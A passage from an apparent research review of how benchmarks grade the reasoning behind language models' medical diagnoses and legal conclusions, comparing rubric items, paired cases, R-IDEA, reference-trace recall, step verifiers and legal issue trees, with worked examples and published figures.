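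Each question has about two near-miss items on average, for a total of roughly 200, or 12% of all items. Five models were tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, both now superseded. Near misses were more frequent on questions that required harder reasoning. This frequency does not measure how often models reach correct conclusions through flawed reasoning, because an answer can contain a near miss and also recommend the wrong treatment. It also covers only the errors that the automated system had listed.

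GAPS criticises HealthBench because people wrote and weighted its items without giving a clear rationale, and because nothing formally links the items to the strength of the medical evidence. A "correct" answer might therefore not match what a guideline recommends. This criticism concerns where the items come from, so a rubric could fully address it and still contain only items about the conclusion. GAPS also relies on human judgment, since its designers chose the levels of harm and decided how the penalties should increase.

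### An experiment that would measure the problem

The proof shows that a rubric with only conclusion items will miss every false reason, but not how many a real, mixed rubric misses. Researchers could measure that by taking answers with correct conclusions and sound reasons, replacing one reason with a false one, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing how far the score falls. PRBench, LexRubric and GAPS do not report such a test.

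Gunjal and colleagues similarly took practitioner-approved answers to about 3,000 HealthBench conversations and made an altered, inferior copy of each. They checked how often model judges of various sizes gave the approved answer the higher score. Every judge did better with a rubric than without one, and the smaller judges improved most. But the published accuracy figures combine all the alterations, so they do not show how often a judge detected a false reason behind an unchanged conclusion. Han and colleagues did plant flawed arguments, but those arguments supported wrong answers, and the study measured whether models followed them.

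Authors' checks on their rubrics do not ensure that the rubrics detect flawed reasoning. The LexRubric team had three models of different sizes answer each question and reviewed the rubric if scores did not rise with model size as expected. Larger models usually reach more correct conclusions, so a rubric could pass this check without detecting any difference in reasoning.

Researchers could also use existing marks to estimate how often correct conclusions come with flawed reasoning. Among the answers that earned the points for the main conclusion, they could count those that missed a reasoning item or received a penalty for bad reasoning. This count would mix omissions with false statements and miss any error that the rubric did not list, but it would give a rough figure for hundreds of legal questions without anyone having to regrade the answers.

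### The case for conclusion items

Conclusion items are cheap to write and mark. The LexRubric team paid each of three legal experts $44 to $74 per question. The 872 questions cost about $154,000, and only 649 of them reached the final benchmark. Much of the experts' work went into setting out the reasons a good answer should contain. An answer key for the case about the car would need only the order in which the creditors get paid.

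It is plausible that graders also find it easier to agree on whether an answer names pulmonary embolism than on whether its explanation is valid. The published figures combine both kinds of item, so they can't be used to check this.

| Benchmark | Who was compared | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| PRBench | Two experts | 0.59 |
| PRBench | The model judge and experts | 0.60 |
| LexRubric | The model judge and experts | 0.59 |
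| GAPS | The model judges and a consensus of five clinicians | 0.77 |

The LexRubric judge and the experts agreed on about four items in five, which is good enough for ranking models. Replacing the judge with GPT-5 hardly changed the order of the 18 models (a rank correlation of 0.998), because mistakes on single items largely cancel out over 12,337 items. But detecting a false reason in a particular answer may depend on a single item, so one mistake by the judge can change the result.

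Deciding whether to trust the reasons in a single answer takes far more rubric items about reasoning than finding out which of two models gives better answers on average. The comparison may need only a few, especially if models with better conclusions also tend to reason better.

### Paired cases

The proof applies to two answers to the same question. Conclusion items can still expose bad reasoning if a researcher asks a second question where the false reason leads to the wrong answer.

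Suppose the second patient has pneumonia. She is also breathless and has the same sharp pain on breathing in, but she has a fever, a cough and a shadow on her X-ray. A model that uses the false premise that pneumonia doesn't cause this pain may diagnose another embolism, and an item that checks only the diagnosis will catch that mistake. The rubric's author doesn't have to predict how the model will word the false premise if she chooses a case where it could change the diagnosis.

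The same method works in law. A model that wrongly applied the 30-day limit to the appeal against the Department of Veterans Affairs would correctly accept a filing on day 19 but wrongly reject one on day 45, because the true limit is 60 days.

#### A test with 217 pairs

*MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) used 217 such pairs from MamaBench, a set of maternal and child health cases. Each pair has a base case and an altered version with a different correct diagnosis, whereas the edits in the audit by Xu and colleagues seldom changed the right answer. The model was a 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 that the team had trained further on clinical reasoning. A model judge compared each diagnosis with the reference.

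The model diagnosed 180 of the 217 base cases correctly. It got the altered version wrong for 42 of those 180 cases, or 23.3%. Adewuyi and colleagues call this percentage the "Bias Trap Rate". The other counts below follow from the published totals.

| | Altered case right | Altered case wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base case right | 138 | 42 |
| Base case wrong | 21 | 16 |

The model was right on 78% of single cases (339 of 434), but it got both the base case and the altered case right in only 64% of pairs. An ordinary accuracy score would not have shown how often the model diagnosed the base case correctly but failed on the altered one.

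These figures come from the version of the model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. It could write up to 3,000 tokens of reasoning, and the team prompted it again if it had not given a usable diagnosis by then. Without the second prompt, the same model got both cases right in only 98 pairs, mainly because it often ran out of tokens while still reasoning. When it answered directly, without written reasoning, it got both right in 116 pairs. A paired score can therefore be low because a model failed to finish its answer.

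#### What a failed pair can mean

The model may have reasoned well about the base case but not known enough about the disease in the altered one, so the 23.3% doesn't measure the share of correct base diagnoses that rested on bad reasoning. Similarly, a doctor could use sound reasoning to diagnose a common cause of bleeding in pregnancy and still miss a rare one.

The counts are consistent with this explanation. The model got 58 of the 217 altered cases (26.7%) wrong, including those where it had also misdiagnosed the base case. If its results on the two cases in each pair had been independent, it would have got both right in about 132 pairs (180 × 159 / 217), close to the actual 138. Most of the failures could therefore reflect how hard the altered cases were.

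Researchers could separate the explanations in two ways. They could give the model a typical textbook case of the disease in the altered case. If the model recognises the disease there, missing knowledge is a less likely reason for the failure. They could also check which wrong diagnosis the model gave, since the Bias Trap Rate counts all wrong diagnoses alike. Repeating the diagnosis from the base case suggests that the model ignored the new findings.

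Some MamaBench pairs differ in several findings, so a failure doesn't show which one the model mishandled. A pair that changed only the fever would be more informative, but changing a single finding often isn't enough to change the correct diagnosis.

A model can reason its way to the right conclusion and still fail on its final answer. In one case, it wrote that the most likely diagnosis was heavy bleeding after childbirth caused by a clotting disorder. When the team prompted it for a final answer, it left out the clotting disorder. The judge accepted the fuller diagnosis but rejected the shorter one.

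Passing a pair is also limited evidence of sound reasoning, because each pair tests only the reasons that its changes affect. A model could diagnose both the embolism and the pneumonia correctly while relying on the false rule that an embolism never causes a fever. Detecting this error would require a third case, in which a patient has an embolism and a slight fever.

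## Grading clinical reasoning directly

A doctor or a model judge can read the reasoning and grade it, which is a more direct way to find false reasons than pairing cases. Graders use scales that medical teachers developed for trainees' notes, compare the model's reasoning with an expert's, or check each step separately.

The pulmonary embolism answer is a good test of these methods. It gave the right diagnosis, scan and drug, but ruled out pneumonia by wrongly claiming that pneumonia doesn't cause pain on breathing in. A good method would lower this answer's score for that error, and would give full credit to an answer that ruled out pneumonia for any valid reason.

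### Scales from medical education

Medical teachers often have to judge a trainee's reasoning from her patient notes. Baker and colleagues published a scale for this, called IDEA, in 2015, and Schaye and colleagues revised it as R-IDEA in 2022. In their October 2026 review of rubrics, Jiang and colleagues compared how consistently graders used the two versions. They reported intraclass correlations, which reach 1 when graders agree perfectly, of 0.53 to 0.64 for the parts of IDEA and 0.84 for R-IDEA.

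R-IDEA has four parts that add up to 10 points. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, the study of blood cancer cases, adapted it for language models, and the descriptions here follow that version.

| Part | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 0–4 | Drawing the patient's findings together into a coherent account |
| Differential diagnosis | 0–2 | Listing enough diseases, in a sensible order |
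| Explanation | 0–2 | Linking the findings to the diagnoses |
| Alternatives | 0–2 | Considering competing diagnoses and the evidence against the favoured one |

Researchers have proposed 6 points as the threshold for high-quality reasoning. The embolism answer would pass easily, since its summary, list of diseases and reasons for diagnosing a clot could all be sound and earn 8 points between them. A strict grader might give it no points for alternatives, while a lenient one might give both because the model discussed pneumonia. An answer could even reach 6 with no points for either explanation or alternatives.

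#### Scores close to the maximum

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model*, used R-IDEA to grade o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from September 2024 that has long been superseded. They presented 20 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in four stages each, from the patient's arrival to the test results. At every stage the model summarised the case and justified a ranked list of diagnoses, for a total of 80 responses.

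Two attending physicians (fully qualified specialists) graded the responses, and 78 of the 80 received a perfect score. In an earlier study of the same cases, GPT-4 received 47 perfect scores out of 80, attending physicians 28 and trainee doctors 16.

The two graders agreed on 79 of the 80 responses, with a kappa of 0.89. But because almost every score was a perfect 10, that kappa depends on the two or three responses that at least one grader scored lower. The scores also do little to distinguish a flawless answer from one that contains a false reason.

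Another result from the same experiment shows that a perfect R-IDEA score may reveal little. For 18 of the cases, Brodeur and colleagues had a list of dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. From the information available on arrival, o1-preview named a median of 92% of them, not reliably more than GPT-4 or the doctors did. Eighteen cases are too few to rule out a real advantage, but the model's lead was much less clear on this measure than on R-IDEA.

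The blood cancer study applied R-IDEA on a larger scale in July 2026. It covered 17 models whose full reasoning traces were available, which excluded the GPT-5 and Gemini models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,008 traces using the clinical scenario and the scale, and a researcher reviewed a random sample of 50. The average score was 8.2, and 91% of the traces scored 6 or more. Yet the average accuracy of all 32 models in the study was only 56%. Models with higher R-IDEA scores tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.56.

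The judge seems to have scored differential diagnosis generously. The traces averaged 89% of the available points for this part of R-IDEA, whereas the models' differentials averaged 44% when other model judges compared them with specialists' lists. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 44% covers all 32 models and is based on their submitted answers. Still, the large gap suggests that a list can look sensible to a judge that has no expert list for comparison. The judge may also have favoured models from its own family, since two of the three highest-scoring models were Claude models.

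Claude Opus 4.6 also searched all 1,008 traces, which include both right and wrong diagnoses, for reasoning errors and found them in 89 (8.8%). The list of errors included contradictions, findings that were not in the case, and biases such as fixing on a first impression. It had no category for false statements about medicine in general, so the claim about pneumonia would not have fitted any category.

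#### Reasoning or documentation

Jiang and colleagues object that R-IDEA measures how well someone has written down their reasoning. Teachers can often treat a full, well-ordered note as evidence that a trainee thought about the case, because writing one takes effort and knowledge, but a language model can produce such a note about almost anything. Attending physicians may have received few perfect scores partly because experienced doctors write short notes.

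Documentation still matters to a reader who has no other information, and a low score for alternative diagnoses is a useful sign that a model considered only one disease. The scale is much less useful for detecting a confident but false explanation.

In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) tried to assess the medical quality of answers separately from how well they were written. Physicians scored each answer from 0 to 1 on seven measures, including diagnostic precision, the differential, use of evidence, depth of justification, clinical plausibility and communication. The answers came from two models that are now old, GPT-4o-mini and the small medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B. The team used 40 rare cases, each in five versions with progressively fewer of the important clues.

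The physicians gave 5,600 marks, with an intraclass correlation of 0.80. In the versions with the fewest clues, GPT-4o-mini still averaged 0.88 for communication, but its mark for diagnostic precision fell to 0.45. Ajmal M. and colleagues focus on fluent answers with wrong diagnoses. Researchers could also use the marks to study the reverse problem, by counting how many answers with full marks for the diagnosis had low marks for evidence or plausibility.

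They also tested whether models could replace the physicians as graders. Four model judges, each given the full case, the scoring guide and the correct diagnosis, marked 142 outputs that the physicians had scored 0.25 or less. GPT-4o-mini gave 68 of the 142 a passing mark of at least 0.75, and HuatuoGPT passed all 138 that it scored in a valid format. These are weak judges by current standards, but a judge that passes bad answers even when given the correct diagnosis is unlikely to do better when the answer's diagnosis is correct and only a reason is false.

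*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes seven domains that a grader scores from 1 to 5: factual accuracy, reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, reasoning about time, uncertainty, safety and communication. Under this rubric, a correct answer with materially invalid reasoning should score poorly on the relevant parts of the reasoning domain.

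The descriptions of the individual scores may partly undo this. A validity score of 3 applies to reasoning with "one or two questionable inferences that do not materially alter the principal conclusion". The claim about pneumonia fits that description, since the diagnosis of embolism is right anyway. The answer would get a middling mark for validity because its conclusion was correct. It could lose more for factual accuracy, where a significant error scores 2, but a grader who thought the error too minor to mislead anyone would also give 3 there.

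Jiang and colleagues say they have not yet tested whether graders agree on the scores, or whether the scores measure what they should and are useful in practice. They propose the rubric as a way to make a grader's decisions explicit, for use with criteria that clinicians have reviewed for each case.

### Comparison with an expert's reasoning

A grader who knows what a good doctor would say about a case can rely less on general impressions. One approach therefore starts from a reference trace, which is reasoning that an expert wrote or that researchers extracted from an expert document such as a published case report.

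MedCaseReasoning, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, has reasoning by clinicians for every case. A model judge looks for each of the clinician's steps in the model's explanation:

reasoning recall = reference steps found in the model's reasoning / all reference steps

Suppose an expert wrote five steps for the embolism case:

1. a recent knee operation raises the risk of a clot;
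2. the swollen calf suggests a clot in the leg;
3. sudden breathlessness and sharp pain fit a clot that has moved to the lungs;
4. the absence of fever and the clear X-ray make pneumonia less likely;
5. the clear X-ray also makes a collapsed lung less likely.

Three answers all diagnose the embolism.

| Answer | Reference steps found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gives all five steps, and adds that pneumonia doesn't cause pain on breathing in | 5 of 5 | 100% |
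| Gives steps 1 to 4 and nothing false | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Gives steps 1 to 3, and says that pneumonia usually develops over days | 3 of 5 | 60% |

The only answer with a false reason has the highest recall, because recall is the share of the expert's steps that appear in the answer, and nothing the model adds can lower it. The last answer gives a good reason for doubting pneumonia but gets no credit for it because the expert used a different one. Recall also tends to be higher for long explanations, since every extra sentence is another chance to match a reference step.

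To catch the false addition, a grader also has to examine the model's own steps. MedR-Bench (Qiu and colleagues, 2025) does this for 957 diagnosis cases and 496 treatment cases, with reference reasoning taken from case reports. According to Jiang and colleagues, it measures the factuality and completeness of a model's reasoning, and the share of steps that contribute something. The false addition should lower the factuality score if the judge knows it is false. MedR-Bench found that models' reasoning could be factually accurate but leave out critical steps, which a single combined score would have hidden.

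Giving credit for valid alternatives is harder. Jiang and colleagues recommend accepting any line of reasoning that covers the same decisions, but the grader then has to know enough medicine to recognise one. In the study of the Spanish residency examination, the judge could label a different reason "valid" but still made mistakes, including rejecting a reason that matched the physician's.

#### A small model with higher recall than GPT-5

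*MedGuideX* used the recall measure from MedCaseReasoning to compare its 9-billion-parameter model with GPT-5. The developers had turned recommendations from clinical guidelines into short computer programs and run them on invented patients to find the right decision for each. They trained the model on questions built from the results. Some of the questions asked how the decision would change if one detail of the patient were different.

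The small model's explanations contained more of the experts' steps (62.8% recall, compared with 50.8% for GPT-5), but GPT-5 diagnosed more of the benchmark's cases correctly (55.0%, compared with 41.4%). The small model may have learned to list the considerations a guideline would mention without weighing them as well as GPT-5 did, or GPT-5 may have reasoned well but written less of its reasoning down, and recall can't distinguish between these possibilities.

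The physicians' comparison of 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly gives better evidence about quality. *MedGuideX* reports the results as percentages that exclude ties. The counts below, calculated from those percentages, cover 40 judgments, 20 from each physician.

| | Small model better | GPT-5 better | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the evidence in the case | 17 | 3 | 20 |
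| Valid reasoning | 23 | 6 | 11 |
| Complete reasoning | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Clear reasoning | 17 | 16 | 7 |

The largest difference was in completeness, which recall also measures. The physicians' preference was weaker for validity, the quality closest to soundness, and in half of their judgments they saw no difference in how well the explanations fitted the evidence. (The developers call this fit "faithfulness", but it does not measure whether the reasoning produced the answer.) So the small model's higher recall probably reflects mainly fuller explanations and, to a lesser extent, better validity.

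Cases that both models get right are likely to be easier than average, so the results may not apply to harder ones. The physicians judged which explanations were better, but to find out how many of the 60 were sound, they would have had to mark the false statements in each one.

### Checking each step

Researchers in mathematics developed process reward models, which judge a solution one step at a time. The name reflects that developers can use the scores as rewards in training. These models can also act as graders, and so can an ordinary language model prompted to do the same. Either kind of verifier reads the question and the reasoning, then marks each step as correct or wrong.

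A process reward model learns from labelled reasoning steps. One automated way to label a step is to have a model continue from it many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. This works badly for grading clinical reasoning. The mistaken claim ruling out pneumonia would score very highly, because it makes the model more likely to diagnose the embolism.

Med-PRM (Yun and colleagues, 2025) instead has a model judge check each step against medical documents it looks up, including guidelines. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yun and colleagues criticised the cheap method for the opposite mistake, giving a low score to a sound early step because the model went wrong later.

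#### Deliberate errors in medical reasoning

Zheng and colleagues built a test of how well verifiers find errors. It has 6,500 medical questions, each with a correct chain of reasoning and a corrupted copy. Language models inserted 14 kinds of error into the copies, such as a false medical fact, an invented test result, a missing safety check or an overly narrow differential. A corrupted chain averages about ten steps, about three of which are wrong.

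Some of these chains still end in the right answer. One published example includes an invented result for alpha-fetoprotein, a protein that some tumours release into the blood. Two later steps rely on that result, but the final diagnosis of immature teratoma, a rare tumour, is correct. At least 700 of the 6,500 corrupted chains keep the right answer, since the team used 700 such chains as a separate, harder test.

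Eighty-six physicians reviewed the material. To measure agreement, another physician independently marked the steps of 1,000 chains based on expert-written reasoning. The physicians agreed on whether a step was wrong for 84.7% of the 5,763 steps in the corrupted versions, with a kappa of 0.69. That is good agreement for medical reasoning, but they still disagreed on about 15% of the steps. These figures don't cover the chains based on model-written reasoning.

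The final labels may also overstate how well verifiers perform. The team kept a physician's correction to a label only if at least two of three language models supported it, and dropped 1,600 questions whose corrections failed this vote. A verifier model would probably have found many of those questions difficult, because they are ones where models disagree with doctors.

The main measure, PRMScore, gives equal weight to finding wrong steps and recognising correct ones:

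PRMScore = ½ × F1 for wrong steps + ½ × F1 for correct steps

F1 for wrong steps combines the share of wrong steps that the verifier flags with the share of its flags that are justified. F1 for correct steps does the same for the steps it accepts. The results below are for the corrupted chains.

| Verifier | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps accepted | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% | 75.4 |
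| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 69.1% | 73.7 |
| Med-PRM | 83.8% | 39.9% | 56.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 15.9% | 39.0 |
| 8-billion-parameter model trained on this benchmark | 75.7% | 95.2% | 86.6 |

QwQ-32B found the most errors because it flagged nearly everything. GPT-5.4, which now has successors, had the best score among the general models but rejected about a quarter of the correct steps. At that rate, a sound answer with nine steps would receive about two false alarms. The false-alarm rate could be lower for sound answers, since a correct step may look suspicious when it is next to an error.

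The model trained on the benchmark did much better, and raised a false alarm on only 2% of the chains that had no errors. But its training errors came from the same process as the test errors, so it may do worse on mistakes that models make naturally. A verifier trained on labels that no physician had reviewed found fewer errors and raised false alarms on 5.6% of the error-free chains.

The verifier's success also depended on the kind of error. It found 97.5% of the steps with an altered number, 67.2% of those with a false medical fact, and 53.4% of the errors that came from skipping a necessary step. The claim about pneumonia is a false medical fact, so even this verifier would miss about a third of such errors.

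#### Whether a right answer hides the error

The 700 harder chains offer some evidence about right answers with wrong reasons. Eight of the nine leading models that Zheng and colleagues tested scored lower on them than on the full test, but the drop averaged only 1.5 points. GPT-5.4 fell 2.6 points to about 73, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell the most, by 3.5 points.

The team also chose these chains because their errors were less severe, which could explain the small drop better than the right answers do. Either way, a correct conclusion does not seem to stop a verifier from detecting errors it would otherwise have found. This is more encouraging than the results of Ajmal M. and colleagues, whose judges were much weaker. But PRMScore doesn't show how many errors GPT-5.4 missed in these 700 chains, and with a score of 73 it could have missed many and also raised many false alarms.

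The errors in the benchmark were inserted deliberately and are usually serious. Under the team's grading rules, 97.3% of the corrupted chains fall in the top two of four severity levels. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that natural mistakes may differ from inserted ones, and suggest having physicians label real model errors to test whether the results carry over.

#### Reasoning that a model actually wrote

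Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, did use real model errors, but on a much smaller scale. They had a small Qwen model recommend the next step in care for 40 real cases from children's urology and explain why. A senior and a junior physician labelled each of the 305 segments of the model's reasoning as correct, incorrect, partly true or inconclusive. The team treated every segment not labelled correct as a problem needing review. The published rates imply that 160 segments were correct and 145 were not.

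The team then tested whether several models could tell the two groups apart. They also tested a method in which a model judges only whether earlier text supports a segment, not whether the segment is correct. The model repeats this check for each supporting statement until it reaches the facts of the case. A segment passes only if every statement in the chain has support and no earlier text contradicts the segment. The method needs no expert reasoning for comparison.

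| Grader | Problem segments flagged (of 145) | Correct segments accepted (of 160) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked directly | 59 | 144 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, asked directly | 63 | 131 |
| Qwen3-30B, asked directly | 6 | 153 |
| Tracing support, with GPT-OSS-120B | 93 | 84 |

When asked directly, models accepted most of the problem segments, and Qwen3-30B accepted nearly all of them. Tracing support caught many more but also rejected almost half of the correct segments. Kohli and colleagues summarise each grader with the harmonic mean of its two success rates, which was 0.58 for the best version of their method and 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A coin toss would score 0.50. Claude also labelled more segments correctly overall, 203 compared with 177 (counts again derived from the published rates), so the new method is preferable only where a missed problem is considerably worse than a false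 alarm.

The false alarms probably arise because the method checks whether a statement has support in the case or in earlier sentences, not whether it is true. True background knowledge, such as "pneumonia usually causes a fever", may have no support in either. The false claim that pneumonia doesn't cause pain on breathing in also lacks support, so the method can flag both or pass both. If an early false statement passes, later steps that follow from it will pass too. Kohli and colleagues describe their labels as a check on structure and not on facts.

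Their results combine segments from good and bad recommendations, so the results don't show how well any grader detects a false reason behind a right recommendation. In the case they discuss in detail, the recommendation itself was wrong. The model advised reassurance and no further imaging for a boy who, according to the physician, needed more tests and possibly a small operation.

### What each method would catch

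The methods would treat the two kinds of answer about the embolism very differently.

| Method | What the grader sees | What the score measures | False reason for ruling out pneumonia | Valid reason that the expert didn't give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-IDEA | The case and the written reasoning | How fully the answer sets out its reasoning | Loses 2 points out of 10 at most | Full credit |
| Recall against a reference trace | The written reasoning and the expert's steps | How many of the expert's steps appear | No effect | No credit |
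| Step verifier | The case and each step | Whether each step is correct | Caught if the verifier knows the fact | Accepted if the verifier knows the fact |
| Tracing support | The case and each step | Whether earlier text supports each step | Flagged if it lacks support | Also flagged if it lacks support |

Only a step verifier is meant to judge whether the claim about pneumonia is true. It is the hardest kind of grader to build because it requires more medical knowledge than one that only checks for an expert's steps. Jiang and colleagues conclude in their review that no single instrument covers all of clinical reasoning. They recommend combining existing instruments, with separate scores for completeness and correctness, items marked as met or not met, and a cap on the total score when an answer contains a dangerous error. Scoring completeness separately would prevent a long list of true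 statements from compensating for a false one.

None of these grades by itself gives the share of correct diagnoses reached through flawed reasoning. To calculate that share, researchers would have to restrict the sample to correct diagnoses, as MedGuideX did, and have physicians mark each step, as Kohli and colleagues did. They would also have to decide how serious an error must be to make the whole answer unsound.

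A study of this kind would need to be fairly large. If physicians found unsound reasoning in nine of 30 correct answers, the rate would be 30%, but the 95% interval would run from about 17% to 48%. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points either way would take about 320 correct answers. If the explanations were as long as the urology ones, each physician would have to mark about 2,400 segments.

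## Grading the structure of legal analysis

Courts publish the reasons for their decisions, so researchers who grade legal reasoning often have a reference trace without paying an expert to write one. Most of their methods divide a judgment into parts, such as the elements of a claim or the steps of a legal test. They then look for the same parts in a model's answer, but an answer can include a part and still get it wrong.

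### Matching the parts of an IRAC analysis

*Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, November 2025) presents a benchmark built from 1,389 Chinese decisions on insider trading, which means trading shares using important information that is not yet public. Legal experts used IRAC to set out the reasoning these decisions follow and turned it into a form with about 40 fields, such as what the inside information was, when the person learned of it and which law applied. Students and a language model filled in the form for each decision, and legal experts reviewed the model's entries.

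A model under test reads the facts and writes its own analysis. The main score is the share of the reference fields that appear in the analysis, averaged over all cases:

IRAC recall = average over cases of (fields matched / fields in the reference)

Dates and amounts must match exactly. For descriptions and legal grounds, a program scores how similar the two texts are in meaning, where 1 means identical, and accepts a score of 0.6 or above as a match.

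This score can miss flawed reasoning, as in the appeal against the Department of Veterans Affairs, filed on day 19. A model that applies a 30-day limit instead of the true 60-day one still correctly answers that the appeal is in time, and its answer has an issue, a rule, an application and a conclusion. Suppose the reference has eight fields: the court, the two parties, the date of the judgment, the date of the notice, the number of days between them, the time limit and the outcome. The answer matches seven, so its recall is 87.5%, the same as for an answer that used the right limit but got one party's name wrong.

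The actual benchmark has a similar weakness. Yu and colleagues list 25 fields for scoring, including the person's name, gender and year of birth. Several others require a legal classification, such as what kind of insider the person was, but only two record the legal provisions. A model could get both wrong and still score 92% (23/25).

A second score is meant to measure coherence. A model judge grades each analysis A (1 point), B (0.5) or C (0), and the score is the average. An A requires correct application of the law as well as clear logic, so a wrong rule that recall misses can lower the grade. The grade doesn't identify the error, because a missing stage and a misapplied rule both lower it. Legal experts agreed with the judge on 88% of 380 outputs.

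In one published case, an official bought 83,700 shares on 11 December 2007, a week before a deal involving the company became public. DeepSeek-R1 analysed the case twice. The first time, it chose its own structure, cited the 2005 version of China's Securities Law, which was in force at the time of the purchase, and got an A. The second time, the team told it to follow six stages, from the formation of the inside information to the penalty. It followed the stages but got a C, having cited the 2019 version of the law, which came twelve years after the purchase.

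Other reasoning models also did worse with the prescribed stages, although the legal models and most of the general ones improved. QwQ-32B's coherence score fell from 94% to 60%, and legal experts who examined individual cases found misapplied provisions and invented analysis. A complete set of headings is therefore poor evidence that the legal analysis under them is correct, at least when the model was given the headings.

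The two scores also rank the models differently. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest recall (72%) but a coherence score of 70%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 66% for recall and 95% for coherence. The judge was DeepSeek-R1 according to the main text, but DeepSeek-V3 according to an appendix. If the main text is correct, DeepSeek-R1 may have favoured its own work. All of these models now have successors.

### Turning judgments into trees of issues

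*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) grades the rulings that lead to a decision as well as the decision itself. Its dataset, LEGIT, contains 24,406 civil and administrative judgments from Korean district courts. It excludes cases in which the judge has discretion over the result, such as the amount of compensation, so that the law should allow only one order in each case.

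In one case, the family of a man who died sued his insurer. The court had to decide whether the policy covered the death, which depended on whether it resulted from an accident that was sudden, fortuitous and external. LEGIT represents the case as a tree. The root contains the family's claim and the court's final order, the next level asks whether the policy covered the death, and the level below contains the three conditions. Each issue pairs a party's argument with the court's ruling on it. Half of the judgments in LEGIT have seven or more issues.

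Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the trees and the facts. The team corrected the 300 test cases by hand, but not the 24,106 training cases. Someone who corrects a finished tree can easily overlook an issue that the model left out. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which also uses a model to extract issues, the annotator makes an independent list before comparing it with the model's.

The facts come from the judgment too, so the models work from an account that a judge has already sorted. LEGIT doesn't test whether a model would pick out the important facts from a lawyer's files.

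#### The 10-point score

For a tree with N issues below the root, the score is

score = 5 if the final order is right + 2 × (issues covered / N) + 3 × (issues covered and decided correctly / N)

Suppose a case has six issues below the root, and two models answer it.

| | Final order | Issues covered | Issues decided correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Right | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 + 0.67 + 0.50 = 6.17 |
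| Second model | Wrong | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 + 2.00 + 2.50 = 4.50 |

The second model found every issue and decided five of them correctly, but it scores well below a model that missed four issues and got one of the other two wrong. This is because the weights give an answer with the right order at least 5 and one with the wrong order at most 5, however good its reasoning. Lee and colleagues chose these weights because the basic aim of the task is to predict the order. That makes sense for comparing predictions, but the separate scores for the three components, which the team also reports, are more useful for assessing the reasoning.

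The issue points can reveal some cases where a model reaches the correct court order for the wrong reasons. Suppose the court dismissed the insurance claim because the death, though sudden and fortuitous, came from an illness and so was not external. A model also dismisses the claim, but says the death was external and not sudden. The model would get full marks under an ordinary answer key, but in LEGIT it would get two of the four issues wrong and lose 1.5 points.

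Of the 12 models tested, all of which are now old, GPT-4.1 had the highest average score, at 5.71 out of 10. The team also used the score as a reward to train a small model, which became more accurate but covered fewer issues.

#### How well graders agree

Seven Korean lawyers, working in two separate groups, graded language models' answers to 44 of the test cases. For each of 300 issues, they recorded whether the answer covered it and whether it reached the court's ruling. The two groups agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). As graders, closed models from OpenAI and Google had an alpha of 0.62 to 0.74 with the lawyers, a range that spans the usual minimum of 0.67. The smallest Gemma model had an alpha of only 0.20.

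Lee and colleagues calculated alpha from the total scores, and half of each total depends on the final order, which is easy to mark. The formula is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose that half of the answers have the right order and two graders agree on every order. Their issue scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points but are completely unrelated to each other. The order then contributes a variance of 6.25 and the issues 1.44, and

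alpha = 1 − 1.44 / (6.25 + 1.44) ≈ 0.81

The graders would get a high alpha without agreeing on the issues at all. The lawyers surely did better, but the 0.87 doesn't show by how much. Agreement calculated on the issue points alone would be more informative.

Marking issues separately seems to help. LexRubric had its judge check each rubric item on its own to make each decision simpler. When model judges instead gave each answer a single rating from 0 to 10, they agreed with one another less, even though they were given the court's full judgment.

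Model judges were more lenient than the lawyers. Gemini 2.0 Flash often gave credit for an issue that the lawyers considered missing or wrongly decided, and rarely made the opposite mistake. It tended to accept legal concepts that were similar to the court's but not the same. The team used Gemini for its main results, so the published scores are probably somewhat too high.

#### Missed issues and wrong rulings

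Lee and colleagues distinguish decomposition errors from deduction errors, and the insurance case contains both. EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, a small Korean model, made a decomposition error by not breaking the question of coverage down into the three conditions, so it analysed the wrong things. OpenAI's o3 made a deduction error, which is a wrong ruling on an issue that the model has found. It considered whether the accident was external, but a paramedic's report misled it into concluding that the man had choked to death.

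Wrong rulings and gaps both made models less likely to decide the issue above correctly, and wrong rulings had a larger effect. These results show how often a higher ruling is right when a lower one is wrong. The wrong-reason rate would instead be the share of right orders with at least one wrong ruling beneath them. The team could calculate this rate from its existing marks but does not report it.

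Answers with higher issue scores also had the right final order more often. Lee and colleagues interpret this strong correlation as a sign that the quality of the reasoning affects the order. Their data suggest that case difficulty could also explain it, because models did worse on every part of the score in harder cases, which had more issues. A hard case can lower the issue score and make a wrong order more likely, even if the reasoning doesn't affect the order.

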